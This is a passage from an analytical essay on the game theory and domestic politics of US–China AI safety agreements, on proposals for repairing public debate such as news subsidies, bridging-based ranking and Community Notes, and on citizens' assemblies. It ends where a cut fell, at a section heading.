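In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiations between states as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each country decides whether to accept the result. Putnam calls the agreements that a country would accept its "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Neither country can amend a deal during ratification without the other's approval, so people who dislike parts of it must accept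 or reject the whole deal.

Ratification in this sense doesn't require a vote. Trade unions can block an agreement by refusing to cooperate with it, and in 1930 Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. A Chinese leader needs support from senior party officials and the military, though outsiders can rarely tell how united they are.

### How division at home affects a deal

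Suppose two countries are negotiating how many inspections of AI data centres to allow each year. The first country wants many, and its legislature will ratify any treaty with at least 20. The second country's leaders will accept at most 60, so any number from 20 to 60 is possible. Now suppose sceptics in the first country gain the power to block the treaty and insist on at least 40. The range shrinks to 40 to 60, and the first country's negotiator can truthfully say that a treaty with fewer than 40 would be blocked. If growing distrust then raises the sceptics' minimum to 70, no number satisfies both countries.

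Opposition at home can therefore strengthen a negotiator's position, but too much of it makes agreement impossible. American negotiators used it in talks over the Panama Canal, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would need the support of at least 67 senators. Before the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but domestic politics in one country or the other defeated them.

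Some kinds of division make agreement easier. Suppose 45 percent of a legislature would accept a treaty limiting the training of new AI models but reject one limiting military uses. Another 45 percent hold the opposite view, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each treaty would win 55 percent of the vote, so the negotiator could offer either one. If 90 percent would accept only the limit on training, the negotiator could offer only that. But this advantage depends on a simple majority being enough to approve a treaty. The US Senate requires a two-thirds vote, so a Senate divided this way would reject both.

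Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to stop holding down domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to overcome opponents at home. Officials in Washington and Beijing who favour safety tests for dangerous AI models could help each other in the same way.

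Hostility between parties offers no such opening. If legislators reject a treaty because the other party negotiated it, changing the terms will not win them over. Public attention can also make compromise harder, because it often draws in people who would lose little if the talks failed. Putnam gives this as one reason diplomats value secrecy, but secrecy leaves the public with less chance to deliberate before the deal is done.

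### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance problems

Even when both countries ratify an agreement, each may be tempted to break it. Two simple games model this temptation. In both, each state either races to develop AI or paces itself, which means going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers show how much one state values each outcome.

| What the state does | Payoff if its rival paces | Payoff if its rival races |
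|---|---|---|
| Paces, in either game | 4 | 0 |
| Races, in an assurance problem | 3 | 3 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In an assurance problem, each party would cooperate if it were confident that the others would. If a state expects its rival to pace with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from pacing and 3 from racing, so it should pace only if p is above 3/4. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 5 from racing instead of 4 from pacing if its rival paces, and 3 instead of 0 if its rival races. It should therefore race whatever it expects its rival to do. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 3, when they could have had 4 by pacing.

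Good evidence about a rival's intentions can be enough to solve an assurance problem, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing the state that races.

In an assurance problem, division at home lowers p. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its promise, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the promise ratified. Suppose Beijing is 90 percent sure that an American president sincerely intends to pace, and 80 percent sure that Congress and the next president would let a sincere promise stand. The chance that the United States paces is then 72 percent, just below the required 75, so Beijing should race even though it trusts the president.

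### Which game describes AI?

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that AI poses two assurance problems, because American companies are racing each other and the United States is racing China. The races are linked because American companies and officials cite the one with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

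Landemore and Tang compare both races to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them for days, only if everyone stays in position. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter chases it only after losing faith in the others. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. If the comparison is right, companies and states need reliable evidence of each other's restraint more than they need a world authority to coerce them.

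*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks a state's outcomes from best to worst as mutual restraint, racing alone, mutual racing and restraint alone. That ranking makes the race an assurance problem by definition. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments prefer mutual restraint to winning. The international relations scholar Robert Jervis analysed arms races under both preferences, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) explains.

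*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control of AI would be, compared with the value of winning. If both think the loss would be minor by comparison, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are nearly level in the race. If both think it would be extremely bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, the states may face an assurance problem, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up.

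Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a stable moratorium, though they think that room is growing as people become more worried. The concession is more credible because two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when that danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels either can last, which is the situation Landemore and Tang describe. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States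 and China.

A third game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who chooses unsafe development in a round scores 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a player who chooses safe development scores 1 and 0.6 respectively. Over a whole game, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe development can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent, and even then the unsafe choice scores more in every round.

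A government that puts the risk at 10 percent and one that puts it at 20 would disagree about whether mutual restraint was worth having. Each must also guess what the other believes. If Beijing thinks Washington would rather win than agree on a shared pace, Beijing should race even if it would prefer mutual restraint. American public debate gives Beijing mixed evidence about what Washington wants. Polls show both fear of AI and fear of falling behind, and President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. If a public agreed on the size of the danger, its government's intentions would be easier to read, though not necessarily more cooperative.

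### What verification must show

Inspectors checking a limit on AI would need to know where the advanced chips are, because a secret data centre could undermine their findings elsewhere. They would also need to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one for customers, and to test models that companies use internally but have not released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder to sustain the longer firms can hide internal progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

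The speed of detection can matter as much as its certainty. Suppose an agreement is meant to last ten years and the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are annual. Two states that comply earn 40 each over the decade. A state that cheats earns 5 a year until inspectors catch it, then 3 a year because both sides race. If it is caught after two years, it ends up with 34, less than it would have earned by complying, but if it is caught after seven, it gets 44. Cheating leaves a state better off only if it stays hidden for more than five years. This calculation fails if a two-year lead is enough to win outright.

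Early warning also protects the state that complies. In the assurance problem, suppose fast detection lets a state that was pacing alone catch up, raising its payoff from 0 to 2. It then needs to be only 50 percent confident that its rival will pace too, down from 75 percent.

Compliance with limits on AI is harder to check than compliance with the 1963 test ban, which each side could mostly monitor from a distance. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power supply, but they reveal little about what its computers are doing. Inspectors inside would see more, but they could also learn commercial or military secrets. Even full access would not settle whether a model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times'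 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The evidence must also come from someone both sides believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival government would be reassured by evaluators who are hired by AI companies and judge them against the companies' own limits. They propose a global citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments. Legislators and voters have to believe the evidence too, because a report that finds no violations will do little to save a treaty if half the country thinks the inspectors are biased or naive.

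### The Paris Agreement

Distrust at home can end an agreement even when nobody has caught a partner cheating. In 2015 almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each sets its own emissions target and reports on its progress. President Obama's negotiators knew they could not get the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty, so in the final hours of the talks they had "shall" changed to "should" in a clause on rich countries' targets. This helped Obama join without asking the Senate.

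The same choice made leaving easier. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, complaining that it let China keep raising its emissions. Polls found that most Americans opposed leaving but most Republicans supported it. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, President Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump took the country out again in January 2026. Better monitoring of other countries would probably not have prevented either departure, because Republicans and Democrats disagreed about whether the agreement was worth having.

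The Paris Agreement survived the first American exit because nearly 200 countries belonged to it. An AI agreement between the United States and China would collapse if either left. The two could limit the damage by taking small steps in turn, so that neither would have given up much if the other stopped. Governments sometimes keep their promises without such protection. After the Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan did what they had promised more than six months before President Carter decided to act on oil prices. Carter could have taken the benefits and done nothing, but he kept his promise, partly because breaking it would have been politically damaging.

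### Companies call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed his position. A few days before Amodei's call, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had quit the industry, accusing them of "gambling with our lives". Fudenberg and Koh also mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

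Anthropic and OpenAI made the only specific promise, which was to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as their own employees. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" and such oversight meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise their calls would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race.

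A government could solve the race between American companies with one law that binds them all, so that they would not need to trust each other. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out Amodei's principles for such legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Companies that tried to agree on limits without a law might breach competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

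No American law can bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China. If American companies were six months ahead, they could delay by six months in total before a Chinese rival continuing at full speed caught up. Using up the lead would also bring the two countries level, which is where Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest. A slowdown by American companies alone could gain limited time, but it would be a poor substitute for an agreement with China.

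### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington in late September. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). CBS News headlined its report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a more tentative agreement to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. The US trade representative said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

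An incident channel would be useful even between states that keep racing, because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It needs no inspectors, but it works only if officials learn of an accident and are willing to report it. The treatment of Li Wenliang in 2020 is a reason to doubt that Chinese officials would always hear bad news quickly. American companies also have reasons to keep accidents quiet, so the reporting duties in California and New York are relevant to diplomacy.

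Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year. They agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasized their differences more. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

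Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that no written statement from the talks contained that military understanding, and that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that officers write the instructions a weapon follows. Both governments can easily accept a promise this vague because each can interpret it to suit its own armed forces. That flexibility would also make it hard to show that either side had broken the promise.

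Just before the Shenzhen meeting, however, the United States tightened its legally binding restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, BigGo Finance reports. Those controls may give American companies more time to pace themselves by slowing their rivals. They may also convince Beijing that Washington wants to win, making either side less likely to trust the other to hold back.

### Britain's proposed compact

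Wider agreements have not filled the gap. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding, but China took no part in negotiating it. The convention also excludes national defence and sets no limit on how capable a model may become. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding declaration at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused.

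Britain has since become more ambitious. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham wants countries to agree on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from criminals. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

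| Initiative | Participants | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Binding | Members' own reports |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | About 60 countries | None | None |
| Calls to slow AI development, September 2026 | Heads of four AI companies | None | Outside evaluators at two companies |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | None | None announced |
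| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | United States and China | None | None announced |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Proposed by Britain | None so far | Independent experts, if countries agree |

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so Trump could accept one without the support of 67 senators, but a later president could abandon it just as easily. The promises made at Bonn were not legally binding either, and governments kept them because influential people in each country already wanted the policies. Britain's best chance in Washington may lie with officials and legislators who already want independent checks on AI and could use foreign pressure to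 win the argument at home.

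## Can the information environment be repaired?

Some of the failures described above, such as party deadlock and vaccine refusal, would probably shrink if public debate improved. Reformers want to pay for reporting, impose legal duties on platforms, reward agreement between opposing groups, train people to resist manipulation, and record where images and text come from. Each of these repairs addresses one or two of the four faults, and researchers have measured the effects of only some of the repairs.

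Several of these proposals came up at the Columbia meeting in February 2026, where one working group looked for ways to change the information environment itself. Haines asked the participants to set aside the question of whether a proposal could pass, because these problems often block their own solutions.

### Public money for news

Steven Waldman, who campaigns for local journalism, proposed raising the number of local reporters to about 20 for every 100,000 people, or one for roughly every four local public bodies. Earnings from the reporting would cover a third of the cost, and donors and governments would pay the rest. That would mean 68,000 reporters in a country of 340 million people. If each cost $80,000 a year, donors and governments would have to pay about $3.6 billion a year.

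One suggested source of funding is a 0.5 percent fee on the American advertising revenue of Meta, ByteDance, Alphabet and X. To raise $3.6 billion, the fee would require $720 billion in such revenue, far more than the four companies earn, so it could only supplement other funding.

Local reporting mainly counters falsehood and fragmentation, because it supplies facts and gives neighbours a common source. The best evidence for it is indirect. Studies found that after American newspapers closed, local governments paid more to borrow and nearby companies broke more rules. These studies measured what towns lose when a newspaper closes, but a subsidised newsroom may not win back the readers who left. Any benefit would also probably end when the subsidy ended.

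Public funding can also expose reporters to political pressure. Joel Simon, who proposed a new public fund for local news, would normally keep its grants below 25 percent of a newsroom's budget, and preferably below 10. He pointed out that the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to American stations, had withstood government pressure over news coverage. But it could not stop Congress from cancelling its funding in 2025. Tax credits for hiring reporters, which Illinois is trying, are harder to use against a particular outlet because every qualifying outlet gets the same terms. New York City's requirement that its agencies spend part of their advertising budgets on local media is riskier because officials choose where to advertise.

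### Duties for platforms

The legal scholar Olivier Sylvain proposed limiting Section 230, which gives American websites immunity from lawsuits, to companies that take reasonable steps against abuse and harm. Haines expects this to reduce false information but not fragmentation or hostility. Even that reduction may be modest, because losing immunity matters only when someone has grounds to sue. Most misleading posts are legal in the United States, including the vaccine stories that did the most damage on Facebook.

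Daanish Masood Alavi suggested that the law regulate how platforms change their ranking rather than prescribe an algorithm. Platforms would have to test any change before using it, keep records that outsiders could audit, and switch the change off in conditions where they had not tested it. They would probably resist because of the cost and having to disclose trade secrets.

Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, goes further and would require platforms to show that their recommendations do not systematically increase affective polarization. With hundreds of millions of users, a large platform could detect much smaller effects than academics can. But experiments on individual users miss effects that reach both groups being compared, so a company could pass the test while making the whole country more hostile.

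The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes duties on large platforms, but none of the breaches behind its first fine, against X, concerned how X ranks posts. The Act has no measured effect on public debate yet.

A more basic objection is that such duties give governments power over speech. John Wihbey proposed a digital regulator that could, among other things, push platforms to rank fact-checked content higher, but someone would have to decide whose fact-checks count. Officials can get this badly wrong, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it stopped Ethyl's competitors from criticising leaded petrol. A regulator with influence over rankings might also have made the scientists' warnings harder to find.

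Berk argues in *Designing for Resilience* that a public body at arm's length from the executive could coordinate research and make recommendations. Berk draws on France, Moldova, Spain and Sweden, but accepts that no country's model will suit every other. Formal distance from politicians offers limited protection, however. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after an unfavourable jobs report, claiming without evidence that the report was "rigged". Rules on testing and record-keeping are safer than rules on content because they require fewer judgements from officials about what people say.

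Tools that users control avoid the problem almost entirely. Myranda, a prototype by Jasper Doeninghaus, gives people a weekly report on what their feeds contained, including how reliable it was and how far it had drifted from what they said they wanted. It can also browse on a user's behalf to shift the platform's recommendations. The data stay on the user's device, and the tool doesn't need approval from a regulator or platform. However, people have to choose to install it, so it will probably not reach many of the people whose feeds are most lopsided.

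### Ranking by agreement

Bridging-based ranking places content higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Suppose a platform has 800 users in one camp and 200 in another, and all of them see the same three posts.

| Post | Larger camp: share who like it | Smaller camp: share who like it | Total likes | Lower of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the smaller camp | 90% | 10% | 740 | 10% |
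| Plan that both camps can accept | 60% | 60% | 600 | 60% |
| Accurate report that embarrasses the larger camp | 20% | 90% | 340 | 20% |

A feed that ranks posts by likes puts the attack first. If it instead ranks each post by its support in whichever camp likes it less, the plan comes first and the attack last. Multiplying each post's shares of support in the two camps gives the same order, with scores of 0.36 for the plan, 0.18 for the report and 0.09 for the attack. If the camps were the same size, the plan would also get the most likes, from 60 percent of people compared with 50 percent for the attack. Bridging therefore makes the most difference where one camp dominates a platform, or where the platform shows posts mainly to people who are likely to react.

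Bridging-based ranking places the accurate report above the attack but far below the plan, because it rewards agreement across political divides, whether or not a post is true. In 1950, for example, a post calling leaded petrol safe would have won agreement across political divides in America, even though leaded petrol was harmful.

The largest field test took place around the 2024 American election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. It randomly assigned 9,386 users to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted supporters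 of both parties would value. A fourth showed posts that defied political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Across all five, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect after a week. The reduction is less than 3 percent of the American gap in 2020, but equals about two and a half years of growth at the long-term rate. Users' knowledge of the news did not improve, and they reported a slightly worse experience. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which suggests that a platform could adopt such a feed without losing much business.

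Only two of the alternatives individually had a statistically significant effect. One added news, and the other moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down. The feed closest to the example above, which selected posts that appealed to both parties, did not have a significant effect, but the experiment was too small to show that any algorithm was better than another.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that these effects can last as long as the algorithm is in use. One-off exercises, such as watching an advertisement or taking a quiz, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the reduction wears off. The researchers expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its own feed, partly because the extension could not reach phones and partly because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post. They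 may be right, but some politicians would also learn to write posts that fool the classifier. Several members of the team are now building such feeds for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets users choose their algorithm.

### Community Notes

X's Community Notes applies bridging to fact-checking. Users write short notes that add context to a post, and other users rate them. In simplified form, the algorithm treats each rating as the sum of three things: how generous the rater usually is, how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint, and how helpful the note is to people of any viewpoint. X shows the note to everyone only if its score for general helpfulness passes 0.4.

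Community notes do more to limit a post's spread when they arrive early. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts in 2023 and compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. A note reduced later reposts by 46.1 percent, but it reduced total reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6 percent, because about three quarters of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

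| Time between the post and its note | Reduction in later reposts (percent) | Reduction in all reposts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6 | 24.9 |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1 | 12.3 |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8 | 4.3 |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2 | 0.1 |

Most notes never appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that 9.4 percent of notes written since 2024 had earned "helpful" status, while 87.1 percent were still waiting for enough ratings from a varied enough group. Quality is less of a problem, since medical professionals who checked 205 notes about COVID-19 judged 97 percent of them accurate. But *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research showing that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising subjects. The system needs agreement between camps, so it works worst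 where the public is most divided. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes also do little to reduce hostility and prompt angrier replies to the posts they correct.

AI has made Community Notes faster. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own staff run AI programs that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the system for X's parent company, reports that AI writers helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86 percent within about a year. The company's own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. When it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, the company's AI writer was first 60 percent of the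 time.

Half of these fact-checks therefore come from one source, which belongs to the platform's owner. Raters from opposing camps should catch a partisan slant, but they may miss a mistake that both camps would believe. On 42 percent of the posts with a helpful note, no human had even proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's work, but volunteers may also be giving up. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found a long decline in the share of new authors who write a second note within four months.

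Notes also often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. Meta ended its American partnerships with fact-checkers when it introduced its own version of Community Notes, which reduced support for the research its volunteers need.

### Training people to resist manipulation

Inoculation, or "prebunking", exposes people to a weak dose of a manipulation technique and explains how it works, so that they can recognise it later. For example, a short video might show how a speaker uses fear to make a poor argument seem convincing. Inoculation targets falsehood and does little to counter hostility.

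The resistance to misinformation that people gain from texts, videos and games fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which the benefit of texts and videos could last a month while that of games faded sooner. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that the effect lasts three months or more when people receive reminders.

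The effects of longer courses seem to last better. *Countering Misinformation Early*, by Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 13,500 teenagers in 583 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Students attended four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Afterwards they were better at telling true health information from false and relied less on unreliable sources. American University (2025) reports that the improvement held four months later and extended to political claims, although the course was about health. The students' parents also became better at spotting false information.

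Six hours of classes cost far more than a video, but schools reach people who would never volunteer for such training. Schools do not reach most adults, so a national programme would take decades to cover the electorate. Researchers also relied on surveys of what students said and judged, which are weaker evidence than what students later share or do. A dishonest government that writes the curriculum could choose examples that teach children to dismiss its critics.

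### Records of origin

Provenance systems attach a signed record of origin and edits to a file, and later tampering breaks the signature. AI companies can also hide a pattern, known as a watermark, in the images or text their models produce, though rewording a text can often remove it.

Provenance records are of little use until most genuine material carries them. Suppose half of the recordings circulating in a crisis are fake, and no fake has a valid provenance record. If 10 percent of the genuine recordings have one, a recording without one is fake with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45), or 53 percent, so people learn almost nothing from a missing record. If 95 percent of the genuine recordings have one, the probability rises to 95 percent.

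Speakers at a Content Authenticity Initiative event, described in *AI and the Future of Knowledge*, argued that provenance could help rebuild trust in authoritative voices, but this effect has not yet been measured. A provenance record identifies who made a file, which reassures only people who already trust the maker. A real photograph with a false caption can still have a valid record. So would the articles by invented journalists that the Iranian campaign placed in real outlets, because those outlets would have signed them. Giovanola would require labels on AI-made political material, but covert operators are the least likely to comply.

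### Priorities from imagined crises

In September 2025, Demos and CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for technology and security, gathered 30 experts to work through four imaginary British crises. Seger describes them as a bank run, a chemical attack that fakes blame on a minority, a legal system unable to verify its evidence, and a foreign power that uses its control of digital services as a weapon. The experts mapped how citizens, companies, officials and attackers would affect each other, then looked for places to intervene. Seven priorities emerged in all four crises:

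- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
- provenance of content and data
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- management of risks from AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- government preparedness, including emergency plans that cover failures of information

The last two could bring the quickest gains, because agreeing in advance who will speak and how fast takes little effort. Such an agreement might have helped before the Southport riots. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, warns that no single British institution is responsible for keeping reliable information visible at such moments.

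Scenario exercises are good at finding missing links of this kind, and a weakness that appears in four different crisis scenarios is a better candidate for repair than one that appears in only one. They can't show how likely a crisis is or how much a remedy would help. In February 2025, the OECD's AI incident monitor logged a study warning that AI-generated news could cause bank runs. It classed the threat as a hazard because no such run had happened.

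Seger says that similar exercises predicted communication failures during COVID-19 and events like those in Southport. *Distillations/Constellations' dinner parties and information ecosystems (2026)* mentions a 2018 scenario about a pandemic of disputed origin. But a fair assessment would also count the scenarios that never came true, and many governments were already planning for a pandemic. The newsletter also suggests imagining a future where the repairs had worked, which might produce different priorities. Experts who start from failures of information will tend to recommend better information, and none of the seven priorities deals directly with hostility between parties.

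### Who would enact the repairs?

Many of these repairs need laws or public money, so they depend on the same weak institutions they are meant to strengthen. Haines calls this a "self-reinforcing dysfunction", and there is evidence for it. Congress cancelled federal support for public broadcasting while local newspapers were closing. Participants at the Columbia meeting thought most of the ideas for social media would help, but many doubted that anyone would adopt a measure strong enough to make a large difference.

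Some repairs can avoid this circle, however. Illinois can subsidise reporters and Bihar can teach students without waiting for a national legislature. Community Notes began as a company's pilot project in 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar features without any law requiring them. But a company can drop what it adopted voluntarily, and the states with the worst politics may be the last to act.

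Small repairs might still make larger ones easier. Local press coverage seems to make members of Congress less loyal to their parties, so subsidies that restored some coverage might weaken the party discipline that blocks federal laws. Nobody has tested whether restoring coverage has this effect, and the process would take years.

Reform could happen faster in a crisis. Haines expects crises to create brief opportunities for reform and wants proposals ready beforehand. Congress can act quickly under such pressure, as it did after the September 11 attacks. But crises also help leaders concentrate power, and a law against falsehood passed in a panic could easily be used to suppress criticism. Reformers could reduce that danger by testing their proposals in a few states first and writing an expiry date into any emergency law.

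## Can citizens' assemblies supply the missing deliberation?

The repairs described so far are meant to improve debate across a whole country. A citizens' assembly instead gives a small group, chosen by lot, the time and information to discuss one question well, in the hope that everyone else will benefit from the result. Cambridge's review board worked similarly in 1976, although an official picked its eight members.

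### From lottery to recommendation

Organisers usually hold the lottery in two stages. They invite thousands of people at random, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes the aim as a "representative microcosm" that everyone has a roughly equal chance of joining. Most people decline, and those who accept are unusually willing to spend weekends on politics. The second draw can correct for age or region but not for this willingness.

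Over several weekends, the members question experts and interest groups, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and draft and vote on recommendations, which they send to the government or parliament that set the question. A group of about 100 can work this way, but it may leave out small minorities. If 2 percent of a country holds some view, a random group of 100 has a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) of including nobody who holds it.

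Deliberative polls, the weekend events that List and colleagues used to study voting cycles, estimate what the public would think if it had time to consider a question, whereas an assembly produces a text that a government could adopt. As Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, participants in a deliberative poll don't try to agree on anything. Their questionnaires are confidential, which reduces the pressure to follow the crowd. In earlier polls, people who only received the briefing material changed their opinions little or not at all, so discussion seems necessary.

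### America in One Room

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, tried it on American partisans in September 2019. His team brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend and gave the same questionnaires to a control group of 844 who did not attend. In groups of about 13, the participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized because, before the discussions, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of a scale from 0 to 10, at least 15 percent of Republicans had chosen the other, and most other members of each party who took a side had leaned toward their party's end.

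By the end of the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues also found large falls in affective polarization, although some earlier research had suggested that discussion would drive the parties further apart.

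Most of the change in policy opinions did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed participants and the control group again ten months later. Participants had moved much of the way back to their earlier opinions, apparently leaving no difference from the control group. Yet a year after Dallas, just before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group.

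Fishkin and colleagues attribute this gap to political engagement, which the weekend seems to have increased. They may be right, but it's odd that votes differed so much when the policy opinions behind them had mostly faded. People who accept a trip to Dallas to talk about politics may also differ from people who only answer questionnaires.

A government that wants advice can use the participants' opinions while they are fresh, but fading is a problem for anyone who hopes such events will repair public debate directly. Even if Fishkin's team held an event of the same size every weekend, it would need about 6,000 years to reach the roughly 168 million Americans who were registered to vote in 2020.

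### What governments did with the advice

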